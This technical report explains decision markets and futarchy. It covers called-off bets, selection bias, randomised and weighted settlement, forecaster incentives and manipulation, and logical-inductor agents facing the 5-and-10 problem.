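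A second exception doesn't involve late information. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the market's choice and therefore, in effect, the bid that decides it. Suppose the one-box contract stands at $990,000 and the two-box contract at $11,000, and a trader considers bidding the two-box contract above the one-box contract. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed and probably worth a million, so the two-box contract is worth $991,000 and the bid can make up to $1,000 of profit. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if the bid succeeds, the predictor very probably predicted it and left the box empty, so the contract is worth $11,000.

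So the traders' own decision theory matters when one of them can settle the outcome, and it also affects who loses money. If the predictor is as reliable about such bids as about everything else, the causal trader pays over $990,000 for contracts that return $11,000 on average. The market still rewards evidential pricing, but one rich causal trader can make it take both boxes.

### Must the prices be right, or only their order?

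Some defenders of decision markets concede that the prices are not causal estimates but deny that this matters, because a decision-maker only needs the best option to have the highest price. One reader of Dynomight's post extended this argument to how traders would adapt. If many people are investigating coin B, traders can profit by buying B and waiting for them to finish, and the market will end up choosing correctly. If most people are merely waiting, nobody finds out anything and the strategy stops being profitable, so traders should investigate for themselves or go back to coin A.

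Dynomight answered with the objection about traders' differing beliefs. The reader replied that if prices make the decision, an option's market wins exactly when the institution chooses that option, so the price settles at the option's conditional value. The reader was right about that, but the dispute is about whether conditional values rank the options by their causal effects.

With a fixed and known closing time, the market will usually flip the better coin. If everyone learns a day before the close whether coin B always lands heads, B's price ends at $1 or $0, and the market chooses correctly either way. With the random closing time, the market flips the coin with the lower chance of heads whenever the close comes before the announcement, because B stands at 74 cents against 60 for A. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if the chance that B always lands heads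 were 45%, its contract would still be worth 62 cents, and the market would flip B even though A's chance of heads is 15 points higher.

Hanson agrees that this design gives biased prices right up to the decision, and proposes changing the list of options. Just before each moment when the market might have to choose, traders would price coin A, coin B and waiting. A contract on flipping B now, before any announcement, is worth 59 cents, which puts A and B in the right order. If the announcement is certain to come eventually, a contract on waiting is worth 83.6 cents, because someone who flips B if it is good and A if it isn't has an 83.6% chance of heads.

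This fixes the example but requires a new market for every possible decision time. It is harder to apply when the new information comes from the trading itself. A decision market gathers people's private knowledge through their bids, so early traders always face, to some degree, Hanson's sequence of price, then information, then decision. Paying people to reveal what they know before the final period reduces the problem, but new information may still emerge during that period.

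Soares mentioned that the order could also go wrong if a rich trader who would benefit from a bad option bought it into first place and kept it there. In an ordinary prediction market, better-informed people eventually take such a trader's money. Here the contracts on the good option never pay out, because the market never selects it, so the people who were right about it earn nothing.

### The bronze bull

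The bronze bull example in the previous section is supposed to show that a market will produce bias even when no outsider supplies secret information. The essay that introduced it includes a small model in which times are good with probability p and welfare is higher in good times than in bad. The policy changes welfare by some amount, and the market approves it more often in one state than in the other.

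Let good and bad times be equally likely, with welfare of 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad, and let the statue reduce welfare by 0.1 in both. The market approves it with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad. Approval then has a probability of 0.5 overall, and by Bayes' rule the chance of good times is 70% if the market approves and 30% if it rejects. So

E[W | approve] = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.75

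E[W | reject] = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

The statue passes. Average welfare would be 0.65 if it were built regardless of the times and 0.75 if it were never built, so the causal values are the same two numbers in reverse. With these figures, the harmful policy passes whenever the probability of good times is between about 13% and 87%.

The bias can also block a useful policy. Suppose a bailout would raise welfare by 0.1, but the market approves it with probability 0.3 in good times and 0.7 in bad times, because people associate bailouts with crises.

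| | Price if approved | Price if rejected | Causal value of approving | Causal value of rejecting | The market's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze bull | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Approve |
| Bailout | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Reject |

The model's weak point is that the essay assumes the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, when they have to come from the prices if prices alone decide. A market with final prices of 0.75 and 0.65 approves the statue every time, in good times and bad. Approval then carries no information about the economy, and the approval contract is worth only 0.65. For approval to stay correlated with the economy, the final prices have to move with it, which requires some traders to know something about the economy.

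The essay's answer is a shared convention, which it calls a superstition. If traders believe that only a prosperous country builds giant bulls, those who expect prosperity will bid for the approval contract, and approval will become more common in good times. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which a belief with no basis comes true because everyone acts on it. The convention also helps traders with private information. Someone who learns that bad times are coming would otherwise have to bet on both contracts and leave money tied up in the one that the market cancels. With a convention, the trader can concentrate on the contract that is less likely to be cancelled in bad times.

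That explains why traders might want a convention, but it doesn't show that one would survive, and Soares's objection is strong here. Suppose that times are good and everyone can see it. The approval contract is worth 0.9 and the rejection contract would be worth 1. If the convention keeps the rejection contract below 0.9, small traders have no reason to correct it, because they expect a refund. But a trader with enough money can buy rejection contracts at prices up to 0.91, switch the decision, and collect 1 on each. The convention is safe only if nobody has the money to do this, or if those who do are unsure whether times are good and afraid of what a rejection would mean.

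A reader of Dynomight's post argued the general case for the other side, using a causal graph in which prices are the only direct cause of the decision. Like Hanson's argument about mechanical decisions, this works only for a trader who already has the relevant information, here the final prices. The economy affects welfare directly and also affects the final prices through what traders know, so for anyone who trades earlier, approval is still evidence about the economy.

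The essay claims that the bias would be common, and worst when information is scattered and each trader has only a rough idea of the times. Its model supports the second claim better than the first, because an uncertain trader has more to learn from the market's decision. Scattered information is also the main reason to set up such a market. How common the bias would be depends on how much information is still reaching the prices when the decisive trades happen, which the model leaves out.

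### Two coins on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned Dynomight's two coins into an actual market. Coin A would land heads 60% of the time, and coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads. Under Bailey's rules, traders would learn which kind of coin B was 24 hours before the market closed. The coin with the higher price would then be flipped, and all bets on the other would be cancelled.

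Coin B's price quickly rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user set up derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained. By the formula above, traders should pay 90 cents if they expect the market to pick the wrong coin about 14% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence about how people price called-off bets. The rules stated the odds, so ignorance of them cannot explain why traders priced the worse coin 30 points above the better one. They were pricing the chance of heads given that the market chose B, as Dynomight had predicted. But the market was not about to make a bad decision, because everyone would know by the close which coin was better. A market that then chose correctly would get heads 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who flipped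 coin A without waiting. The early price would mislead only an outsider who acted on it before the announcement.

The newsletter compares the set-up to gerrymandering, an abuse that a designer must guard against but that doesn't discredit elections themselves. It lists three artificial features: traders know the exact odds, someone reveals the answer for one option before the market closes, and the market's own price determines which bets stand. The first only makes the bias easier to see. The second causes the problem, and Hanson would agree. The third is how Hanson's proposal is supposed to work, although the newsletter suggests that a council or an average of several markets could decide instead.

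The newsletter also reports a match of rock paper scissors between Manifold's traders and a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles locked in a move before the market opened, and the traders played whichever move had the highest price. Contracts on that move paid out if Manifold won the best-of-seven match. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round. Manifold won 4–3. The newsletter expresses doubt that this was a meaningful test. That doubt is reasonable, because a player choosing at random would win such a match about half the time.

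### Car features at Ford

There is less evidence from companies that wanted useful answers. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. In one set of markets, Ford employees bet on whether possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a threshold of focus-group interest at a stated price. Each contract paid out if the feature reached the threshold, and trading started at 0.5.

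Contracts trading below about 0.7 turned out to be much too expensive. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the threshold. The software does not seem to explain the overpricing. It quotes prices automatically and might have held them near the starting value, as the two economists first suspected, but the pattern was much the same when they looked only at trades after the 25th, 50th or 100th in each contract. Ford's sales forecasts, which ran on the same software, also showed no such bias.

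The essay about the bronze bull offers decision selection bias as the explanation. Employees might think little of a car vacuum but reason that if managers paid to test one, they must know something in its favour. This reasoning only makes sense if Ford refunded bets on features it didn't test. According to the 2013 draft, focus groups eventually saw every feature, so Ford never cancelled trades. Ford later told the economists that customers had not seen some of the features, and that it may have cancelled those trades instead of settling them at zero. The abstract of the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), mentions an optimism bias only at Google, whereas the draft also named Ford.

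The correction allows for a more mundane explanation. Suppose a feature traded at 0.4, Ford never tested it, and the data recorded the result as zero. The price would look 40 points too high even if it perfectly forecast how the feature would have done in a test. If Ford tended not to test low-priced features, this alone would produce the pattern in the draft, even if traders inferred nothing from the managers' choices. The prices did influence some decisions. InternetNews' *Ford taps cloud based prediction market* reports that Ford abandoned early work on the vacuum after the market showed little interest, and also dropped plans for its own bike carrier.

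The records cover only the first 15 days. After that, Ford began paying traders according to final market prices instead of focus-group results, so they had to guess what other traders would think. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which features Ford tested and how it settled the bets on the rest.

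## Can random choice make a decision market causal?

Ford could have removed much of the doubt about its feature markets by using a lottery to choose some of the features it tested. Employees then could not have read a test as a sign that managers saw promise in the feature. Hanson and Dynomight have both recommended such lotteries for decision markets, although Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, expects them to be expensive. Whether a lottery makes prices causal depends on how the payouts account for it. In Newcomb's problem, it also depends on whether the predictor can foresee the draw.

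### A forecaster who gains by lying

A forecaster can have a reason to mislead a decision market even when no new information is coming. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no way of scoring forecasts always makes honest reports the most profitable. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit.

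The company pays forecasters using a scoring rule, a formula that compares a forecast with the outcome. Each forecaster is paid the improvement in score over the previous forecast. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. Under the quadratic rule, moving a probability by d to its correct value earns 2d² on average, so correcting the solar forecast should earn 2/9.

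But an honest report makes wind look better, so the company invests in wind and never finds out how solar would have done. The forecaster then earns nothing, because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the forecaster instead says that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and pays the forecaster the 2/9 on average.

Random choice alone does not remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the company takes the favourite 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. An honest forecaster earns 0.022 on average, because the company tries solar in only one case out of ten. A forecaster who lies about wind earns 0.168, even after the occasional penalty for the false forecast.

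### Dividing by the probability of the choice

The repair proposed by Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, is to pay more for forecasts about unlikely choices. The decision-maker commits to a rule that turns the final forecasts into a probability φ_j for each option j, and every φ_j must be greater than zero. After drawing an option at random, the decision-maker scores only the forecasts about that option, and divides each score by the probability the option had. Write G_j for the average score that a forecaster would gain on option j if the company tried it. Then

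expected payment = Σ_j φ_j × (G_j / φ_j) = Σ_j G_j

The probabilities cancel, so the average payment is what it would be if the company could try every option and score every forecast. A forecaster can still influence which option the company takes but no longer gains by doing so. In the energy example, the honest forecaster now earns 2/9 (about 0.222), and the liar loses 0.098.

The lottery must give every option a nonzero probability. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will certainly not take. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both of them, so no payment rule can make each strictly prefer to report what they believe. Dynomight's theorem about refunds relies on much the same observation, but it doesn't apply to the lottery because the lottery sometimes selects the option with the lower price.

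*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the scheme into tradable contracts. A contract pays $1/φ_j if the decision-maker draws option j and a specified outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, and buyers get no refund of the price. A contract on an option with a 1% chance of being drawn therefore usually pays nothing, but it pays $100 when it wins. Traders don't need to know φ_j, which depends on later bids, as long as they trust that it will be above zero.

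These papers are about honest reporting, but the weighting also removes the selection bias described in the previous section. The following calculation is original to this report. In the bronze bull example, welfare is 0.9 if the statue goes up in good times and 0.4 if it goes up in bad times. Let the market draw approval with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad. A contract that pays W/φ if the market draws approval is worth

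0.5 × 0.7 × (0.9 / 0.7) + 0.5 × 0.3 × (0.4 / 0.3) = 0.65

This is the causal value of approval, whereas the called-off contract was worth 0.75. Approvals are more common in good times, but each one then pays proportionately less. For the same reason, Dynomight's coin B would trade at 59 cents, one cent below coin A, no matter how much the traders expected to learn before the close. This method, called inverse probability weighting, works here because only chance determines the draw once the market has set φ.

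Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the incentives on simulated learning programs. Each program received private clues about two urns and reported the chance that each urn was of the type the decision-maker wanted. Under the weighted rule, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision-maker always chose the urn rated most likely to be of that type, they learned to manipulate the choice, although the decisions were often still good.

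### Betting only on the lottery

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, a 2025 reply to Dynomight, uses a lottery differently. The decision-maker cancels all bets 99.9% of the time and is then free to act on the prices. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the decision-maker picks an option at random, regardless of the prices, and only these bets stand. Traders therefore care only about how an option turns out when it is picked at random, so the price should settle at E[U | do(a)].

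A reader commented on the post that Chen and colleagues had already analysed this sort of scheme, but the post's author doubted it. Both designs try options at random, but Chen and colleagues' design settles bets after every decision, so the decision-maker must choose by the stated probabilities every time. Under the 2025 scheme, the decision-maker can follow prices, private information or political pressure in 999 cases out of 1,000 without affecting any bet.

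The effect of random choice depends heavily on which bets stand. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers an institution that flips a coin for a fraction ε of its decisions but settles bets on all of them in the usual way. If the market alone would approve the bull in good times with probability a, the coin changes this probability to (1 − ε)a + ε/2. With the figures above, flipping a coin for 5% of decisions lowers the price of approval only from 0.75 to 0.745, while rejection trades at 0.655. The institution would have to flip a coin for more than half of its decisions before the price of rejection exceeded the price of approval.

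The essay argues that settling bets only on the lottery also fails, because traders will price in their bids' influence on ordinary decisions. But a bet that stands only if the lottery picks an option pays nothing extra for that influence. The influence does matter to traders with something else to gain from the decision, such as a contractor who wants the work. It can also matter if the institution's usual behaviour affects what happens in the lottery rounds, and a predictor can create that connection.

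### The lottery and the predictor

A reader of the 2025 post applied its scheme to Newcomb's problem, using markets on whether the institution would get the million. Suppose the predictor cannot foresee the lottery and fills the opaque box based on what the institution does in ordinary rounds. If the institution usually takes one box, the opaque box is full even when the lottery picks both, so the forecasts for both choices rise towards 100%. Taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000, and the institution switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, and both forecasts fall to zero. Taking both boxes still looks better by $1,000, so the prices can settle only at zero.

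The extension to weighted contracts is original to this report. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full, and suppose the predictor knows only the probabilities φ₁ of taking one box and φ₂ of taking both. The draw then reveals nothing about the contents, and contracts that pay the money received divided by φ are worth

one box: φ₁ × (q × $1,000,000) / φ₁ = q × $1,000,000

both boxes: φ₂ × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000) / φ₂ = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

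These are the causal values from the standard problem, so the market favours both boxes.

If the predictor foresees the draw, the box is full with probability q₁ when the draw is one box and a different probability q₂ when it is both. The prices become q₁ × $1,000,000 and q₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Dividing by φ still cancels the probability of the draw, but the correlation between the draw and the box remains. If the predictor is right about 99% of draws of each kind, the prices are the familiar $990,000 and $11,000, and the market favours one box. The reader reached the same answer for the 2025 scheme when the predictor can foresee the lottery.

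The table gives the results for both designs. The weighted market selects its favoured option 99% of the time. The other design settles bets only when a lottery, held 0.1% of the time, picks between the options with equal probability. A predictor that knows only the probabilities fills the box with a probability equal to the institution's overall probability of taking one box, as Bell and colleagues' predictor does.

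| Design | What the predictor knows | Price of one box | Price of both boxes | Usual choice | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted contracts | The probabilities | $10,000 | $11,000 | Both | $10,990 |
| Weighted contracts | The draw, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 | One | $980,210 |
| Bets on the lottery only | The probabilities | $500 | $1,500 | Both | About $1,500 |
| Bets on the lottery only | The choice in every round, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 | One | About $989,500 |

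A random draw can therefore replace the intervention do(a) only if it is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues state a condition for experiments: the predictor must not foresee the assignments. This condition also applies to markets, and the same question arises for agents that explore at random.

Even slight information about the draw can change the result, because the one-box price is higher whenever q₁ exceeds q₂ by more than 0.001. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee such a gap. If the institution takes both boxes 99% of the time, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time without knowing anything about a particular draw. It always leaves the box empty, so the two-box price stays higher and the institution still usually takes both boxes.

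### What the lottery costs

A lottery must sometimes pick an option that looks worse according to the forecasts. If the company in the energy example draws the weaker option one time in ten, its chance of a profit falls by only 0.7 percentage points. The harm could be far greater with medical treatments or wars, and people might not believe that the decision-maker would obey the draw. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager using such a market to choose between two software developers, and concede that hiring the slower one because of a draw is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome result, the weaker option's real probability of being chosen is zero, and traders again have an incentive to lie.

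Hanson also suggests using the lottery only to block changes, by randomly cancelling about 5% of those the market has accepted. An institution loses less by occasionally skipping a change it wanted than by making one it didn't want. If traders could bet separately on the cancelled cases, their bets would show that the bronze bull lowers welfare. When the market approves the statue, there is a 70% chance that times are good, so welfare averages 0.85 if the lottery cancels the statue and 0.75 if it goes up.

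Rare draws also lead to large payments. A 1% chance multiplies every score by 100, and the decision-maker's largest possible payment grows without limit as an option's chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest working back from a budget. For each option, the decision-maker divides the largest possible unweighted payment by the budget to get the option's minimum probability. The favourite gets the rest. If the largest unweighted payment is $500 for each of ten options and the budget is $50,000, every option needs at least a 1% chance, which leaves 91% for the favourite.

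The 2025 scheme has a similar problem, because few people will research a bet that stands only one time in a thousand. The post proposes multiplying the stakes by a thousand. A sponsor who would ordinarily spend $10,000 to attract traders offers $10 million instead, and keeps the money if the market cancels the bets. The post estimates that an insurer would take on this risk for about $10,010. Multiplying the stakes amounts to dividing by the probability of settlement, as Chen and colleagues do. One reader objected that traders' money would be tied up in the meantime. Another suggested running 1,000 markets at once and settling one chosen at random, so that traders could use the same money in all of them.

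### The contractor's bid

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes how someone with a stake in the decision could exploit rare settlement. A government must choose between Pork, Inc. and a better firm called Honest Little Guy. It settles bets only on the 1% of decisions that it makes by coin flip. Otherwise it gives the contract to the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. Pork buys bets on itself to keep its price higher. Let B be the value of the contract to Pork, L the money it has at risk in the market, ε the share of decisions made by coin flip, and α the rate at which the government follows the prices. Then

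Pork's expected gain = (1 − ε) × α × B − ε × L / 2

The last term has a division by two because the coin picks Pork only half the time. Pork gets the contract through its higher price in 79.2% of cases and loses its money in 0.5%. Setting the gain to zero gives

L = 2 × (1 − ε) × α × B / ε

which is about 158 times the value of the contract. This somewhat overstates the temptation, because it assumes that Pork would get nothing without manipulating the price. If the government would have chosen Pork in the 20% of cases where it ignores the prices, the break-even sum falls to about 119 times the contract's value, which is still enormous.

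Other traders could push the price back, but they have little reason to. Someone who ties up $1 million for a year in a bet on Honest Little Guy, expecting a 5% profit if the bet stands, makes $250 on average, because the bet stands in only 0.5% of cases. The same money in government bonds paying 5% would earn $50,000. When a reader of the 2025 post raised a similar worry, the post's author replied that everyone would make bets 1,000 times larger, so manipulators could expect to lose as much as in an ordinary market.

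That reply works if traders can use the same money in many markets, or can promise money they owe only if the lottery settles their bet. An exchange handling thousands of decisions might arrange this, but a government awarding a few large contracts probably could not.

Dividing by φ does not remove Pork's motive either, since Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters gain nothing from the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall depending on the chance of rain, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore honesty with a payment that offsets whatever the forecaster stands to lose from the decision, so that only accuracy affects the forecaster's total. But to set that payment, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster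 cares about the hall. In an open market, the government would need to know which traders had a stake and how large it was. The mayor's decision also has no effect on whether it rains, so the mayor can check the forecast either way, whereas the government sees only the performance of the contractor it hires.

### Designs without a lottery

One way to avoid deliberately bad choices is to pay forecasters for predicting something other than the result of the decision. In the simplest design from Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, the decision-maker has a private clue about one of the options, and forecasters predict what the clue is. Suppose the clue is favourable two times in three if the option is good and one time in three if it is bad. Someone who gives the option a 60% chance of being good should then forecast a favourable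 clue with probability

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 53%

and the decision-maker can convert the 53% back into 60%. Because payments depend only on the clue, forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision, and the decision-maker can always take the best option.

A decision-maker with no clue of their own can get one from an adviser for a share of the profits, or pay two people for matching reports, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. All three versions require clues that are independent once the truth about the option is fixed, and the last two also require that the people supplying the clues not collude with the forecasters. In Newcomb's problem, the natural clue would be a blurred glimpse inside the opaque box. The institution would learn from forecasts of that clue how likely the box was to be full, but it would still need a decision theory to choose how many boxes to take.

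In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a limit on what an expert with a share of the profits can be induced to reveal. The expert recommends an option and forecasts its result, and the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. An expert paid only for accuracy would prefer to recommend a certain failure, which is easy to forecast, over a promising gamble. They show that a payment that never discourages the best recommendation can strictly reward honest forecasts of the recommended option's expected utility, but not of any other feature of its results, such as the variance.

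Every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In one simple rule, an expert who forecasts an expected utility of m receives m × U − m²/2, where U is the utility the decision-maker gets. If the recommended option's expected utility is μ, and μ is positive, the expert does best to forecast m = μ and earns μ²/2 on average. This average payment increases with μ, so the expert also wants to recommend the best option. If a profit is worth 1 and a loss 0 in the energy example, the expert earns an average of 0.08 by recommending wind and 0.056 by recommending solar.

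With several experts, the rule must also ban short selling, because short sellers profit when the project does badly. This differs greatly from an ordinary decision market, which relies on sellers to lower prices that are too high. With shares, the answer to Newcomb's problem also depends on how the expert reasons. An expert trying to maximize the shares' value will recommend one box if they reason evidentially and both if they reason causally.

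*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, the cases may never come, and there may be no forecast that remains correct once the government responds to it. Making a separate forecast for each possible response avoids this problem. But the paper proves that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts in general, because a forecaster may steer the decision towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

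The paper offers two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster the utility of the result plus a bonus for accuracy, Δ × S, where S is an accuracy score between 0 and 1. If Δ is less than the difference in expected utility between any two options, the forecaster can't gain by steering the decision to a worse one. In the energy example the difference is 1/15, so a Δ of 0.06 works. The bonus rewards accuracy about more than expected utility. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which applies only to rules that must work for any beliefs the forecaster might have, because here the decision-maker knows in advance that the options' expected utilities differ by more than Δ.

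The other remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and correct the score for it, so that forecasters gain nothing from choosing easy cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper's estimate requires at least two observations of each option, so it suits repeated decisions.

Boeken and colleagues assume that nothing influences both the decision and its outcome except through the forecasts. A predictor that foresees the decision violates this assumption, because whatever it reads to make its prediction also affects the choice. Over repeated rounds, the million would usually be there when the decision-maker took one box and rarely when they took both. A forecaster paid for matching those records would report the conditional values, and a decision-maker who acted on the forecasts would take one box.

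## How does a logical inductor become an agent?

The markets described so far mostly depend on people who study the options and bet on them. In a logical inductor, the traders are computer programs and the contracts concern mathematical claims. Some of these claims can be about the agent's own choices, because what a fixed program will output is a mathematical fact even before anyone has run it. An agent can therefore use the inductor's prices to forecast what it will do and what it will get. But an agent that acts on those forecasts can get stuck on a bad action, and most of the additional parts of these designs are meant to prevent this.

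### A market whose traders are programs

On each day n, a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences, and the inductor sets a price for every sentence, at which it will buy or sell shares. A trader is a program that takes in the price history and issues orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

*Logical Induction* illustrates exploitation with a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has risked at most about t/2 dollars, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits a market if its possible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. The possible values are those under any assignment of truth values that the proved sentences have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a market that no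 efficiently computable trader exploits.

The paper proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Every trader has some prices at which it makes no trades. The construction combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

The criterion makes prices reflect patterns long before proofs are found. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of theorems, though the nth takes far longer than n days to prove. If the inductor kept pricing them well below $1, a trader could buy each one, wait for the proof and make unlimited money. The nth theorem's price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows.

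Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They also say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", meaning what would follow if a false sentence were true. This matters for an agent because "I take this act" is false for every act the agent does not take.

### Prices on the agent's own behaviour

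Since the prices are also the output of a program, sentences can refer to them. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling at that price, no price would balance the market. *Logical Induction* therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so that between any price where a trader buys and any price where it sells, there is a price where it does neither.

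If the threshold is p instead of 50 cents, the sentence's price converges to p. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

A program can use this in place of a coin. In the talk *What Would I Do*, Scott Garrabrant describes a program that outputs "left" if the inductor gives "left" a probability below p, and "right" otherwise. In the long run, it behaves much like a coin that lands on "left" with probability p. It may still produce long streaks of one output, because the theory guarantees only that the proportion of "left" comes arbitrarily close to p again and again, not that it stays there.

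### The 5-and-10 problem

The simplest agent built on an inductor takes the act a with the highest conditional expected utility, E_n(U_n | A_n = a), where A_n is the agent's act on day n and U_n is its utility. This is EDT's formula with the inductor's prices as probabilities.

These expectations correspond to called-off bets like those in a decision market, and traders can build such bets from ordinary shares. To bet on B conditional on A, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells x shares of "A", where x is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of "A". The sale pays for the purchase. If A is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If A is true, the trader gains 1 − x if B is also true and loses x if it isn't.

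Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tries this agent on a choice between $5 and $10. Its utility is the amount it takes divided by 10, and its rule is:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise A_n = 10

It would be natural to expect the agent to learn to take the $10. But for some logical inductors it converges to taking the $5. Garrabrant imagines an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to force the following prices:

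| Act | Utility if the agent takes it | Expectation the trader forces | What happens to the trader's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | They settle at an accurate price |
| Take $10 | 1 | 0 | The market calls them off |

The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5. Like the rich trader who could block a policy in a decision market, this trader gets its money back and can do the same the next day. Other traders may know that the $10 is worth twice as much, but they don't have enough money to move the price, and their bets would earn them nothing. The prices therefore satisfy the no-exploitation criterion even though one of them is badly wrong. The trick works only if the result of each choice is known by the next day. If results come more slowly, the trader can use it on days that are further apart.

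This shows only that the criterion does not rule out failure, not that every logical inductor would fail. A reader asked whether such a rich trader was representative of the difficulty. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in the discussion, replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. The reader also suggested funding other traders to keep the market's probability for each act above ε. Eisenstat answered that this would not hurt the rich trader, which loses money only if the agent takes the $10.

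### Making the agent try both

Garrabrant's repair puts two clauses in front of the comparison, with ε a small number such as 1%:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the $5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the act with the higher conditional expectation.

Suppose the rich trader is still forcing its prices and the agent keeps taking the $5. The probability of "A_n = 10" eventually falls below ε, and the second clause makes the agent take the $10. The trader's bets on that action now stand, and it loses money because it valued something worth 1 at 0. It could prevent the clause from applying by keeping the price of "A_n = 10" above ε, but then it would pay at least ε per share each day for shares that turn out to be worthless. Either way, the trader eventually runs out of money.

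The expectation conditional on taking the $10 then rises to 1, and the agent takes the $10 whenever it isn't exploring. It takes the $5 in about a fraction ε of rounds, because the first clause applies whenever the market assigns too low a probability to its taking the $5. With ε at 1%, it averages 0.995 a round instead of 1.

An agent can be uncertain about its own act and still evaluate its options badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is above zero, so the conditional expectation exists, but it is an expectation about a malfunctioning agent. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it learns nothing about the right path. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat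 those rounds as a special case and ignore their results when making ordinary choices.

### LIEDT and LICDT

In Garrabrant's repair, the probability of an act determines whether the agent explores. A later version uses a separate sentence S_n to decide this:

S_n is true if and only if P_n(S_n) < ε

This is the self-referential sentence from above with ε as its threshold, so its price converges to ε. The inductor cannot do much better than giving it probability ε, and neither can any predictor that runs in polynomial time. When S_n is true, the agent explores by taking the act that the inductor considers least likely given that the agent is exploring. If there are k acts, the agent then takes each at least a fraction ε/k of the time in the long run. When S_n is false, the agent chooses by one of two rules:

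LIEDT: take the act a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a)

LICDT: take the act a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n)

LIEDT and LICDT are logical-induction versions of EDT and CDT. LIEDT values an act by what happens when the agent takes it for any reason, while LICDT counts only the rounds in which the agent took it as an experiment. These pseudorandom experiments are meant to stand in for the intervention do(a), as the lottery did in some decision markets. Both agents also consider what they observed before choosing.

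The two rules give an act the same value if the agent takes it only when exploring, because all the agent's evidence about the act then comes from exploration. The values can differ only for acts that the agent also takes deliberately, and only if deliberate and exploratory choices lead to different results. In the 5-and-10 problem the results are the same, so both agents learn to take the $10.

### The chicken rule

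The problem is older than logical induction. The proof-based agent in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) searches for formal proofs of the utility that would follow if its algorithm selected each policy. *Embedded Agency* gives a simple agent of this kind for the 5-and-10 problem. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

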